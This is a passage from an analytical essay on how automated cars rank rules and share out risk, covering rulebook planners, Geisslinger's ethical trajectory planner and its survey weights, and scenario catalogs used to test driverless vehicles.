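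In one example, a car comes up behind an obstacle. It can stay blocked, squeeze past inside its lane, or cross the lane boundary on a shorter or a longer path. The rulebook ranks not getting blocked highest and taking a short path lowest. Keeping clear of the obstacle and staying in the lane are in between, with neither ranked above the other. Staying blocked is therefore the worst option, and the shorter crossing path is better than the longer one, but the ranking leaves open whether squeezing past is better than crossing the line. In planning tests for a Renault Zoe, the car stayed in its lane when lane-keeping was ranked above clearance and crossed the boundary when the order was reversed. Either seems fine if the obstacle is a parked van. If it is a cyclist, the highest-ranked rule is the problem, because it makes passing too close a better option than waiting.

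### Minimum-violation planning

Minimum-violation planning uses a ranked rulebook to choose a car's trajectory. In effect, the planner keeps the trajectories with the lowest violation score on the top rule, then narrows those to the ones with the lowest score on the next rule, and so on. It doesn't forbid any trajectory outright, so the car always has one to follow, even if every option is very bad.

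This procedure needs a complete order, so developers must first decide how to rank every unranked pair of rules. They may also merge rules of equal rank into one score, such as a weighted sum, and add new rules at the bottom. None of these steps reverses a preference in the original rulebook. A regulator could therefore publish a short, incomplete rulebook, and manufacturers could complete it in different ways without contradicting it, which is perhaps the format's most attractive feature for lawmaking.

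In one of nuTonomy's tests, engineers fed the planner data showing that two nonexistent vehicles had appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, both approaching at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h) and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed nearly 13 m to stop and could not avoid a collision. With a single rule that scored every collision by impact speed, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake. The engineers then split the rule, giving avoidance of collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoidance of those caused by others. The car now stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side, at a higher impact speed than in the first case.

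Ranking by fault comes close to the German commission's ban on sacrificing the uninvolved, since the driver in the opposite lane has done nothing wrong. It also suits the manufacturer's legal interests. But because the ranking is strict, it puts avoiding a dent in an innocent driver's bumper above avoiding a fatal crash with a wrong-way driver.

Xiao and colleagues rank every rule against every other. They sort the rules into classes of equal rank and put all the classes in order, a structure that the follow-up paper *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calls TORQ, for "total order over equivalence classes". Their planner first looks for a trajectory that satisfies all eight of their rules. If none exists, it relaxes the lowest class, then only the next one up, then both together, and so on through the combinations.

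Xiao and colleagues also use this procedure to grade driving. Their co-author Anne Collin and three colleagues had proposed using rulebooks in safety assessment in 2020, because nobody can write down the right maneuver for every situation in advance. In Xiao and colleagues' version, a trajectory fails if the planner can find a better one. In one scenario, a hand-drawn trajectory broke only the minimum speed rule, with a violation score of 0.682 on a scale from 0 to 1. It failed because the planner found a trajectory that scored 0.539 on the same rule. The researchers concede that failing a car for driving slightly worse than the planner's trajectory could produce far too many failures, and they suggest adding a "provisional pass".

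In another scenario from Xiao and colleagues, a car is behind a parked vehicle, with pedestrians nearby. The best trajectory under their ranking was to stop there, because stopping broke only the lowest-ranked rule, minimum speed. They thought this might not be desirable, so they also relaxed the lane-keeping rule and got a trajectory that went around the vehicle. This was sensible, but it departed from their ranking. A strict order cannot express that waiting is fine for ten seconds but absurd for an hour. German law gives the decision to a human supervisor in such cases.

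### Rule 7 as a rulebook

Rule 7 of the German commission is already a ranking, so it should suit this format better than most ethical content. In a hypothetical case, a dog runs in front of an automated car on a village street. The car can brake in its lane and hit the dog. It can swerve right and hit an empty parked van, at a speed low enough to leave the car's passengers unhurt. Or it can swerve left and cause a cyclist to fall and break a wrist.

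| Trajectory | People injured | Animals killed | Property damage | Distance outside lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0 | 1 | €0 | 0 m |
| Swerve into the van | 0 | 0 | €8,000 | 1 m |
| Swerve toward the cyclist | 1 | 0 | €200 | 1.5 m |

The commission put people first, then highly developed animals, then ordinary property. It did not rank lane-keeping, which goes last here because staying in the lane matters mainly for the harm it prevents. The planner first compares injuries to people and rules out swerving toward the cyclist. It then compares harm to animals and rules out braking in the lane, which would harm the dog. Only hitting the van remains, so the planner does not need to compare property damage or lane-keeping. From best to worst, the options are hitting the van, braking in the lane and swerving toward the cyclist, even if repairing the van would cost €80,000.

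The Road Traffic Act gives a different result because it fixes only the top priority, human life. If we read it as leaving animals and property unranked, hitting the cyclist is still the worst choice, but there is no ranking between braking, which is worse for the animal, and swerving, which is worse for property. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) uses the same pair, the safety of property and the safety of animals, to illustrate rules that cannot be compared.

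Leaving conflicting rules unranked is honest if lawmakers have not decided which takes priority. The car still has to act, so a developer will choose which rule it follows, and two manufacturers may choose differently. But anyone reading the rulebook can see that the law has not settled the question.

### The road tanker

If the van were a tanker full of heating oil and "people injured" counted only those in the collision itself, the table would look much the same, and the car would swerve into the tanker to spare the dog. Oil could then run across the road and injure people far from the crash. The commission itself raised this objection to its rule.

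One fix is to widen the violation measure to include people hurt by the consequences. If the impact has a 2% chance of rupturing the tank, and a spill would injure five people on average, swerving into the tanker scores 0.1 expected injuries, compared with 0 for braking and 1 for swerving toward the cyclist. The car therefore brakes and hits the dog, which seems right.

This repair requires a forecast of the tank's contents, the chance of a leak and the traffic that will reach the oil. It also means that hardly any trajectory scores exactly zero, because the measure now includes remote chances of harm. Hitting the empty van might carry a 3 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone in the car, while braking hard for the dog might carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of injury from a rear-end collision. Under a strict ranking, the car would brake because of that difference of 2 in 10,000, even though the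 dog would die. Since two trajectories almost never carry exactly the same risk to people, the ranks for animals and property would almost never affect what the car does.

A threshold brings them back. Wongpiromsarn gives each rule a tolerated level of risk and counts only the excess:

excess = max(risk − threshold, 0)

A threshold of 0.01 expected injuries gives a sensible answer in both cases. The expected injuries from hitting the van and from the rear-end collision both count as zero, so the car spares the dog and hits the van. Hitting the tanker carries 0.1 expected injuries, well above the threshold, so the car does not swerve into it.

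But the same threshold would let a car choose a maneuver with a 0.9% chance of injuring somebody over one with almost no risk, to save a fence. A fleet that did this 1,000 times a year would injure about nine people to save fences, which is what rule 7 was meant to prevent. A threshold of 0.0005 would still handle the van and the tanker, and would limit injuries to about one every two years. That is much better, but somebody would still have to defend the number in public, whereas the original ranking didn't require the commission to name one.

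A cruder fix, which needs no forecast, would use the orange plates displayed by vehicles carrying dangerous goods in Europe. A programmer could add a rule against hitting anything with such a plate and rank it between the rules protecting people and those protecting animals. The car would then hit a dog to avoid a tanker, but it would still hit the tanker to avoid a cyclist, even if the spill could injure far more people. Ranking the plate above people would be worse, because the car would then knock down a cyclist to avoid grazing a nearly empty tanker.

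### One ranking, several answers

Thresholds also change the meaning of a ranking in more ordinary situations. Wongpiromsarn considers a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with a group of pedestrians on the sidewalk 25 m ahead. Somebody may stumble into the road whatever the car does. Others will cross if the car slows down, because they think it is letting them go first. The violation score for a collision is the square of the impact speed.

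| Maneuver | Chance of collision | Score if it happens | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going at 15 m/s | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slow gently, at 1 m/s² | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
| Brake to a stop, at 4.5 m/s² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep going, but 1 m to the side | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Slowing gently makes a collision less severe but ten times as likely. Avoiding pedestrians ranks first and lane-keeping second. Traffic flow and passenger comfort rank last, with neither placed above the other. Even with this ranking, any of the four maneuvers can come out best. If the designers tolerate a collision risk of 1 in 1,000, the car keeps going. If they judge by the worst case but tolerate a score of up to 175, it slows gently. If they tolerate no collision risk, it stops, unless they accept being 1 m off course, in which case it moves over.

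The ranking puts pedestrians first, so someone who read only the ranking might not expect the car to pass them at full speed. The example also assumes no oncoming traffic. Wongpiromsarn mentions a real incident in Romania in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving around a person who had fallen onto the road.

*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) uses such thresholds in a planner that merges onto a highway between two other cars. The planner ranks avoiding collisions first, then not forcing the driver behind to brake, then keeping a three-second gap, then comfort. For the first three, it measures risk by the average violation in the worst cases. It had 50 milliseconds for each decision and found its final trajectory within 22, not counting the time to estimate the risks by simulation. Strict rankings are therefore fast enough for driving, provided the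 risks can be estimated quickly enough.

The thresholds in this test are generous. The three-second gap rule allows a shortfall of two seconds, so a gap of about one second is acceptable. The braking rule allows a car to make the driver behind brake at 2.75 m/s², although the German intersection rules treat 1 m/s² as endangering someone. These were simulation settings, not proposals for public roads. Still, a regulator who approved only the rules' names and order would have approved a three-second rule that a car can satisfy with a gap of about one second.

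### Differences of degree and number

A strict ranking works well when one rule must always take priority over another. If no amount of comfort can justify a collision, engineers can rank avoiding collisions above comfort without deciding how much comfort would offset one. A strict ranking also makes a decision easy to explain, because engineers can point to the highest-ranked rule on which the chosen trajectory did better than the alternative.

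Most priorities in traffic are not absolute, however. In Xiao and colleagues' scenario with the parked vehicle, one hand-drawn trajectory came slightly too close to a moving car, with a violation score of 0.01, and also strayed out of its lane. The planner's alternative kept the full distance and strayed about as far, but it was so slow that its violation score on the minimum speed rule was 0.742. The ranking still preferred the planner's trajectory. Many drivers would give up a little clearance to avoid driving that slowly, and they might be right to. The ranking could allow this only through a threshold, which would then apply in every other situation too.

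Small harms to many people cause a similar problem. If injuries outrank annoyance, no number of annoyed residents can outweigh one slightly bruised passenger. Within a single rule, the outcome depends on how the score combines several violations. Suppose a car should leave cyclists 1.5 m of space but must pass either one cyclist at 0.9 m or ten cyclists at 1.3 m each. Passing the ten is better if the score is the worst shortfall (0.2 m versus 0.6 m), but passing the one is better if the score is the sum of the shortfalls (0.6 m versus 2 m). Chang and colleagues use the worst shortfall for clearance from other vehicles, offer the sum as an alternative, and point out that the choice can change which trajectory ranks best.

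They also convert the ranking into a single number for comparing test runs. Each broken rule carries a penalty of 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it, so breaking one rule is always penalized more than breaking all the rules below it. This is useful for a benchmark, but it penalizes a car that strays 1 cm out of its lane as much as one that strays 1 m.

### Who should set the order

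Censi and colleagues argued that national and global regulation, following an informed public debate, should set the important priorities and the rules on safety and liability, rather than engineers. Manufacturers would be free to settle the rest. They considered only the top priority of human safety beyond discussion. They also suggested learning some of the less critical rules and priorities from data, so that a car can adapt to local driving culture. That is reasonable for deciding how far to stay from a parked car, but a planner that learned its priorities from drivers who tailgate would follow other cars too closely.

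Researchers can also ask people which of two drives they prefer. Chang and colleagues checked their rulebook against a public dataset of these preferences and report that it fits them well. Wongpiromsarn points out that people disagree about the best way to drive, so no single order could suit everybody. Still, the fit is decent evidence for the order of everyday rules such as lane-keeping and comfort. It is much weaker evidence for rule 7, because preferences between ordinary drives do not show whether a dog should outrank a van. A majority preference also would not settle how much risk pedestrians should bear, especially if most of the people asked were drivers.

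The German commission, an expert body, set an order, and the Bundestag then enacted only the top of it. Parliament could go further without writing the software. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups. A parliament could debate the order of those groups, since none will debate 200 scoring functions, and require manufacturers to publish their thresholds and how they settled each unranked pair.

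## Sharing out risk with a cost function

In the example of the dog, the van and the cyclist, the outcome of each trajectory was certain. A real planner only has forecasts. Every way of passing a cyclist carries some chance of hitting her, so a constraint like "never endanger an uninvolved person" would rule out every trajectory, and the car would stay where it was. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. The constraint "never choose to hit an uninvolved person" would hardly ever apply, because until the last fraction of a second the car is only choosing between, say, a 1% and a 3% chance of hitting someone.

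Franziska Poszler, a business ethics researcher at the Technical University of Munich quoted in European Scientist, says earlier attempts to program cars with fixed ethical rules failed because in many traffic situations every option violated one of the rules. She and two engineers therefore worked on how a car should divide risk among the people around it.

Cars divide risk in ordinary driving too. An automated car between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right raises the cyclist's risk by moving right and its own passengers' risk by moving left. It has to choose a position even if David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo, is right that the unavoidable-crash dilemma is a myth. According to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), he says a driverless car should in theory never get into a situation where it cannot prevent the accident.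 The child who ran out from behind an SUV in Santa Monica makes that hard to believe.

### Probability times harm

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, define a person's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the estimated harm:

R = p · H

A neural network forecasts where other road users will be over the next two seconds, and the planner calculates p from the chance that they and the car will overlap. H runs from 0 to 1. It is the probability that the collision would cause at least a serious injury, which the researchers estimated from American crash data. It depends mainly on how abruptly the crash changes a person's speed:

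Δv = (other party's mass / combined mass) · relative speed

The angle and point of impact also matter, and people not enclosed in a vehicle have a separate, steeper curve. The planner leaves out property damage, in keeping with the German commission's rule 7. It also leaves out harm to animals, so it would ignore the dog.

Multiplying probability by harm gives a 50% chance of harm 0.02 the same risk as a 1% chance of harm 1. Many people would not consider a likely bruise as bad as an unlikely catastrophe, which is one reason the planner doesn't rely on total risk alone.

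### Five principles in one planner

The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2023, and most later work on the subject starts from it. Ten times a second, its planner generates a set of possible trajectories and calculates the risk to everyone under each one. It discards trajectories that are physically impossible, lead to a collision or exceed a maximum acceptable risk, then picks the one with the lowest cost from those that remain. If none passes, it chooses from the least bad trajectories.

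In his dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) uses simple two-person cases to show why no single principle for dividing risk is enough.

| Principle | Cost | What it would choose on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest total risk | J_B = sum of all R / n | A 50% chance of the worst harm for one person, over a 50% chance of harm 0.6 for each of two |
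| Equal treatment | J_E = average difference in R between two people | The worst harm for both people with certainty, over a 10% chance of harm 0.1 for one |
| Protection of the worst off | J_M = (largest H)^γ | Certain harm of 0.6 and 0.5, over a 50% chance of the worst harm for each |

The exponent γ scales down the worst-off cost, which would otherwise swamp the others because it leaves out the usually tiny probabilities. The fourth principle, responsibility, gives a discount r to the risk of anyone who helped create the danger, for example by running a red light. The whole formula is:

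J = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − (w_B / n) · sum of r·R

The weights w set how much each principle counts. Since r is always below 1, everyone's risk still counts to some degree, and endangering a rule-breaker never lowers the cost in itself.

The planner then adds costs for slow progress and discomfort, so it will accept some extra risk to arrive sooner, up to the maximum acceptable risk. In one simulation, the car is behind a slow scooter on a country road with trucks coming the other way. It overtakes if there is no limit, but stays behind the scooter if the limit is 1 in 10 million, even though the planner has no written rule about overtaking.

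German law has long had a doctrine of permitted risk, under which society tolerates the dangers of motor traffic for its benefits. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Ito on Permitted Risk in the Age of Autonomous Driving*, 2026), Keiichi Ito objects that individual drivers bear almost all the blame when harm occurs. Ito thinks this is untenable once software replaces the driver's judgment, and wants to shift liability to public authorities. A legal limit on risk per maneuver would strengthen that case, because an authority would have approved a numerical level of risk.

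### Two people and two actions

Suppose action A gives two people a risk of 0.02 each, while action B gives one of them 0.03 and the other none.

| | Action A | Action B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 0.04 | 0.03 | B |
| Highest individual risk | 0.02 | 0.03 | A |
| Difference between the two | 0 | 0.03 | A |

The formula divides total risk by the number of people, which shrinks B's advantage on total risk to 0.005, while A's advantage on equality is 0.03. If we leave out the worst-off term for now, B wins only if total risk has more than six times the weight of equality.

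Geisslinger got his weights from an online survey with nine choices of roughly this kind, each between two options affecting two people. Averaged over 247 usable responses, the weights were 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for the worst off and 11.7% for equality. Total risk has about 4.6 times the weight of equality, and the planner would choose A by a small margin.

The planner's worst-off term depends only on harm, not risk, so it may not favor A, even though A also seems to protect the worst off by keeping everyone's risk at or below 0.02. If every possible collision is equally severe, the term is the same for both actions and doesn't affect the choice. If A means a 2.5% chance of harm 0.8 for each person and B means a 10% chance of harm 0.3 for one, the risks are the same as before, but the term now favors B. Even with γ at 10, this outweighs everything else in the formula. "Worst off" can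 mean the person most at risk or the person who would be hurt most badly, and anyone who approves a planner with this principle should ask which it means.

### Results in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner on 2,000 traffic scenarios, some recorded and some deliberately dangerous, weighting the principles equally. Geisslinger repeated the test with the survey weights. The table shows the total harm from all simulated crashes. Geisslinger reports one figure for harm to all other road users and another for harm to vulnerable road users, so the figures for other vehicles are the first minus the second.

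| What the planner minimizes | People in the car | Vulnerable road users | People in other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk term | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Only the car's own risk | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Only total risk | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Only inequality | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Only the largest harm | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| All three, with survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |

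Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner more than halves the harm to pedestrians and cyclists. People in other vehicles took on about twice as much extra harm as people in the automated car (1.07 against 0.51), so Geisslinger's description of this as a shift of harm from pedestrians and cyclists to the automated car is only partly right.

The fairness terms also add little protection for vulnerable road users. A planner that only minimized total risk protected them almost as well as the combined planner, so most of the benefit comes from counting other people's risk at all. A planner that used only the principle meant for the worst off was worse for pedestrians and cyclists than a selfish planner, probably because it ignored how likely each crash was and so accepted likely crashes to avoid unlikely ones that would be slightly more severe.

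The maximum acceptable risk made a bigger difference than the choice between selfish and ethical weights. Adding a limit of 1 in 100,000 to the combined planner cut total harm from 15.21 to 12.00. Tightening the limit to 1 in a million raised total harm to 12.73. The other vehicles in the simulation follow fixed paths and don't react, so a car that slows down to be safe may get hit from behind.

For the same reason, Geisslinger could not test the responsibility principle. The totals are also small. One severe crash can add almost 1 to a total, so the difference of 0.33 between the selfish and combined totals is weak evidence. The much larger gap between the planners that consider risk and the one that doesn't is more convincing. TUM (2023) announced that road tests with its research vehicle EDGAR would follow.

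### Planners from 2025 and 2026

When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, its own sensors may show that the maneuver is safe, but the other driver does not know it is coming. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate each risk twice, once from the car's perspective and once from the other road user's. In 683 simulated scenarios, a planner that balanced both perspectives lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with one that used only the car's perspective, but it raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. A purely altruistic planner did worst overall because it put so much risk on the car.

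This is an improvement because it lets engineers count being unpredictable as a harm to others. But hardly any models exist of what other people expect a car to do, so the researchers set that uncertainty by hand at three levels. They also criticize the 2023 planner for treating risk as the same from both sides. They are right about uncertainty but less fair about severity, since the planner's harm formula gives a cyclist a much higher harm value than the driver who hits her.

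Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, use the same harm formula and the same three principles to train a driving program by trial and error on recorded American traffic. They report less risk to road users than with the methods they compared it to. The program also earns 25 points for reaching the destination, loses 10 for hitting a vehicle, and loses 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It loses 15 for leaving the road too, so on points alone, that is as bad as hitting a pedestrian. The separate risk term should correct much of this, but a public debate probably would not have produced that scale.

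*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) instead judges trajectories by how well they align with the reasons of the people they affect. This could suit cases where a car passes a cyclist legally but too close for comfort, because the cyclist's complaint is not mainly about the probability of injury.

### Body mass, age and type of road user

Rule 9 of the German commission bans distinctions by personal features. Geisslinger replies that the planner uses none, since the harm model leaves out age, gender and quality of life. He and his colleagues also gave up some accuracy to treat people equally. In the crash data, impacts on the driver's side looked worse because the passenger seat is more often empty, so they made the model symmetrical to keep the planner from favoring drivers over passengers.

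Mass is less straightforward because the formula includes it, and a pedestrian's mass is related to age, sex and physical constitution. In practice, it hardly changes the result. If a 1,500 kg car hits someone at 36 km/h, the formula gives a change in speed of 34.2 km/h for an 80 kg adult and 35.5 km/h for a 20 kg child. A manufacturer could assign every pedestrian the same mass, lose almost no accuracy and avoid the argument about using personal characteristics. A vehicle's mass affects the result far more, but it isn't a personal characteristic of the occupants.

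Leaving age out of the harm model is harder to justify, because an 80-year-old is more likely than a 30-year-old to suffer a serious injury in the same collision. A model that ignores this underestimates the older person's risk, so the planner will have the vehicle pass her too fast or too close. Including age would protect her better, but it would conflict with the Road Traffic Act's ban on weighing personal features. It seems better to leave age out and rely on the duty to take special care near old people and children.

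The type of road user is the easiest distinction to defend. Someone may cycle in the morning and drive in the evening, so being a cyclist is more a situation than a personal feature. Geisslinger also points to European rules that require cars to take vulnerability into account. But the category has to stay narrow. ISO's definition of vulnerable road users includes people with disabilities, and a harm model that gave them their own curve would be distinguishing people by physical constitution. Finer categories can also backfire. If a model accounted for the protection helmets give, the planner would pass closer to cyclists who wear them.

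The responsibility discount could reintroduce age as a factor. A child who chases a ball into the road is breaking a traffic rule, so the planner could assign her part of the responsibility and give her risk less weight. Geisslinger and colleagues want the discount partly to discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of a car they know will stop. They concede that a planner cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger, and they leave the size of the discount to future research. It should be zero for anyone who might be a child, but then the car has to recognize children, and the planner would discount an adult's risk but not a child's for breaking the same rule.

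### Weights and the ban on offsetting victims

Adding up risks lets a benefit to one person outweigh a danger to another. Geisslinger relies on the German commission's argument about forecasts and considers its condition of equal risk reduction to be met.

His own results do not really support him. Compared with the planner that ignores risk, the combined planner lowers harm by 23% for people in the car, 51% for people in other vehicles and 81% for vulnerable road users. But both groups of vehicle occupants suffer more harm than they do with the selfish planner. The simulation did not include human drivers, who would be the most relevant comparison.

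The argument from forecasts also weakens as a crash approaches, because the planner keeps using the same formula. Suppose that in the earlier case of the failed brakes, a collision is certain whichever way the car goes, and the harm would be 0.9 for each of the four people on the crossing and for the man on the sidewalk. The equality and worst-off terms are the same for both trajectories, and nobody has broken a rule. The planner therefore chooses the trajectory with the lower total risk and steers the car into the man on the sidewalk, in breach of rule 9.

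In *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (2021), Geisslinger and four colleagues, including Christoph Lütge of the German commission, pointed out that a trolley follows its track if nobody acts, but a planner has no such default. The car calculates every trajectory afresh, including the one straight ahead, so its designers cannot claim that it merely let something happen.

A programmer could protect the man by having the planner discard trajectories that leave the road toward a person before it compares costs. The planner already discards some trajectories at this stage, so this strict priority would be easy to add. Like the strict rankings of rules, it would need a threshold, because the forecasts assign a tiny probability even to physically impossible collisions.

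### Moral choices in a parameter file

According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) object in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. The worst-off principle is a good example of one taken out of context. It comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who meant it for the basic institutions of a society, where it protects people with the poorest prospects in life. The planner applies it to whoever would suffer the worst injury in the next two seconds, and that person may have excellent prospects.

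Geisslinger combines the principles because he accepts that they conflict. The weights then determine how the conflict is resolved, and they are three numbers in a file that few people will open. In the two-action example, raising the ratio of the total-risk weight to the equality weight from 4.6 to 6.1 would move the danger from two people to one.

Geisslinger and colleagues reply that speed limits and safety distances already contain implicit moral choices, and that their planner at least makes them explicit. They published the code and want society to agree on the weights. This is a fair reply, and better than what most manufacturers offer. But the survey doesn't yet provide that agreement. Most participants were young men, most were from Germany, and their answers varied widely. Geisslinger acknowledges that averaging the answers gives a compromise, not a consensus.

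The survey also didn't ask participants how much danger to a cyclist they would accept to arrive a minute earlier, though the weight of risk against speed may be the most important one. The planner trades risk against keeping up speed and staying near the middle of its path, and Geisslinger set those weights by experiment.

Kirchmair and Paulo have since written a book on the subject, and Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, quotes its conclusion: "Like it or not, we the people have to decide who to save". The public would probably struggle to decide whether equality deserves a weight of 12% or 20%. People could more easily judge a table showing who gets hurt under each setting, and a regulator could require manufacturers to publish one.

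## Scenario catalogs and the choice of what to test

A table of who gets hurt depends on the scenarios used to produce it. Geisslinger's totals came from 2,000 simulated scenarios, and another 2,000 with more schools might have given different totals. Companies, researchers and approval authorities maintain catalogs of scenarios for testing or approving a system. The people who fill a catalog decide which dangers a car must cope with before it goes into service. If a danger is missing from the catalog, the car isn't tested on it, however strict the pass mark is.

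### Experts, recordings, crash reports and generated scenarios

Experts derive scenarios from laws, system specifications and hazard analyses. On motorways, this can be quite systematic. The German report *Evidence-based derivation of base scenarios for the highway* (2022) aims to describe the whole driving task by combining steady driving, transitions and interactions. A town street has many more elements to combine, and Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) warn in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* that experts cannot work through all the combinations.

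Recorded traffic fills some of the gaps. *scenario.center* (Schuldes, Glasmacher and Eckstein, 2024) presents methods for turning real-world recordings into a scenario database. The recordings help only if they captured some sign of the danger and were made in places that resemble the car's operational design domain (ODD). Recordings of a junction will not show, for example, a blind man who avoids it because it frightens him.

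Crash reports show what hurts people, but they contain little about how everyone was moving before the impact, and they omit collisions that the police never hear of. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) therefore supplements these reports with dashcam video and recordings from instrumented cars.

Generative AI is the newest source of scenarios. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) review 31 studies of such methods in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving*. Some use language models to turn an accident report into a script for a simulator. Others train simulated road users to make the car commit errors. These methods make rare events easier to produce, but the results need checking. A language model can write a sensible description but include movements that no real vehicle could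 make, and a simulated adversary can learn to exploit a quirk of the simulator instead of a weakness in the car.

### A child behind a parked van

Suppose an engineer writes a scenario based on a crash report, "A child steps out from behind a parked van." To make it testable, she chooses the quantities that matter, gives each a range and divides the range into steps. The figures here are invented for the driverless taxi in Town East.

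| Parameter | Range | Step | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed | 20–40 km/h | 5 km/h | 5 |
| Distance to the child when she comes into view | 8–40 m | 4 m | 9 |
| Child's speed | 1–3 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 5 |
| Child's height | 0.9–1.4 m | 0.1 m | 6 |
| Rainfall | 0–2.4 mm/h | 1.2 mm/h | 3 |

This one sentence produces 4,050 test runs. In 630 of them, the car cannot stop before reaching the child's path, given the reaction time and wet-road braking from the zebra crossing example.

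The scenario now specifies only the child's height and speed. She doesn't hesitate, turn back or chase a ball unless the engineer adds that. If the engineer leaves out height, the simulator will use its default pedestrian, who is probably an adult. This matters a great deal when the pedestrian is behind an ordinary parked car, because an adult's head shows above the roof and a small child's does not. Behind a van, it hardly changes when the pedestrian comes into view.

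The ranges then go into a catalog entry. *A Reproducible Reference Architecture for Automated Driving Scenario Databases* (2026), from the Spanish research center Vicomtech, proposes a structure that uses three ASAM file formats. For the child and the van, such an entry might look like this.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier and version | A permanent number; version 2, after somebody added the child's height |
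| Road (OpenDRIVE file) | Two-lane street with a parking bay |
| Behavior (OpenSCENARIO file) | The van stands still; the child runs out when the car reaches the set distance |
| Tags (OpenLABEL file) | Minor road, parked vehicle, pedestrian, blocked view, rainfall up to 2.4 mm/h |
| Parameters and origin | The ranges above, with the crash report as the source |
| History | Earlier test runs and their results |
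| Status | Draft, validated, published or quarantined |

The tags connect the entry to an ODD. Some tags only name a thing, such as "pedestrian", while others carry a value, such as the rainfall. An engineer testing the taxi searches for tags that match its ODD, narrows the results by value and leaves out unapproved entries.

Each tag has to come from a defined vocabulary. The British taxonomy of 2020 has no term for children, so a catalog that used only its terms could not tag this entry "child". The height would still be in the behavior file, but an engineer searching for tests with children would not find the entry. The proposed structure also has no separate field for who is at risk. Tags can record that information if somebody adds the words to the vocabulary and uses them.

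### What coverage counts

Nobody can run every combination for every entry. As Kusano and colleagues describe it, ISO 34502, the 2022 standard on scenario-based safety evaluation, suggests dividing the hazardous situations into segments and testing representatives of each. In their example, a car pulls out of a driveway in front of the automated one. Testers vary the parked vehicles that block the view, because these matter, but they don't vary the number of lanes, because it makes no difference whether the road has two or five in that direction. Coverage then means having enough representatives of every relevant segment, and somebody has to judge which differences are relevant.

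Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, turn coverage into a percentage. They divide the number of scenario classes that occurred in a set of test drives by the number of classes that are possible:

coverage = classes observed / classes possible

In their example, the car turns left or goes straight, oncoming traffic is present or absent, and a pedestrian crosses or doesn't. That makes 2³ = 8 classes. A recording that contains only one of them has 12.5% coverage.

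The percentage helps find gaps, but it depends on which features somebody chose to list. Say a company has tested all eight classes and reports 100%. A colleague then proposes recording whether the pedestrian uses a wheelchair. The four classes with a pedestrian become eight, and if nobody has tested a wheelchair user, coverage drops to eight of twelve classes, or 67%, although the car and the tests haven't changed. A company that reports coverage to a regulator therefore has a reason not to add the feature, unless the regulator fixes the list.

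### Waymo's collision-avoidance library

For the launch of its driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo used more than 13,000 test scenarios in which another road user does something surprising. In 48% of them, the possible collision is with a pedestrian or cyclist. Kusano and colleagues began with the library for suburban Chandler, Arizona, removed scenarios that no longer applied, such as those involving roundabouts, and looked for missing ones. Waymo's cars had encountered eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas, and groups of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in Chandler. Engineers staged new scenarios on a test track, including a pedestrian who breaks out of a crowd and another who jumps from the back of a double-parked truck.

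Waymo also checked the library against 419 simulated collisions that followed a test driver's takeover and in which another road user had caused the conflict. The library did not cover 106 of them, or 25%. The most common omission was vehicles leaving driveways and parking spaces in unusual ways. Waymo added scenarios for the missing cases and deserves credit for publishing the figure, which suggests how much a catalog can miss if its makers never compare it with real driving.

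The library deliberately covers only conflicts that other people start. A Waymo car driving past a stopped school bus would not belong in it, because neither the bus nor the children do anything surprising. Waymo relies on other methods for these conflicts, and the Austin episode shows that those methods need as much scrutiny as the collision tests.

### Shared catalogs and the neutral body

The largest shared catalog is probably Britain's Safety Pool, which the University of Warwick and the company Deepen AI built. The World Economic Forum and the British government's center for automated vehicles support it, according to Safety Pool's *Introduction* (2021).

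| Catalog | Size | Who runs it | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Pool | More than 250,000 logical scenarios | University of Warwick and Deepen AI | Credit-based, with public and private libraries |
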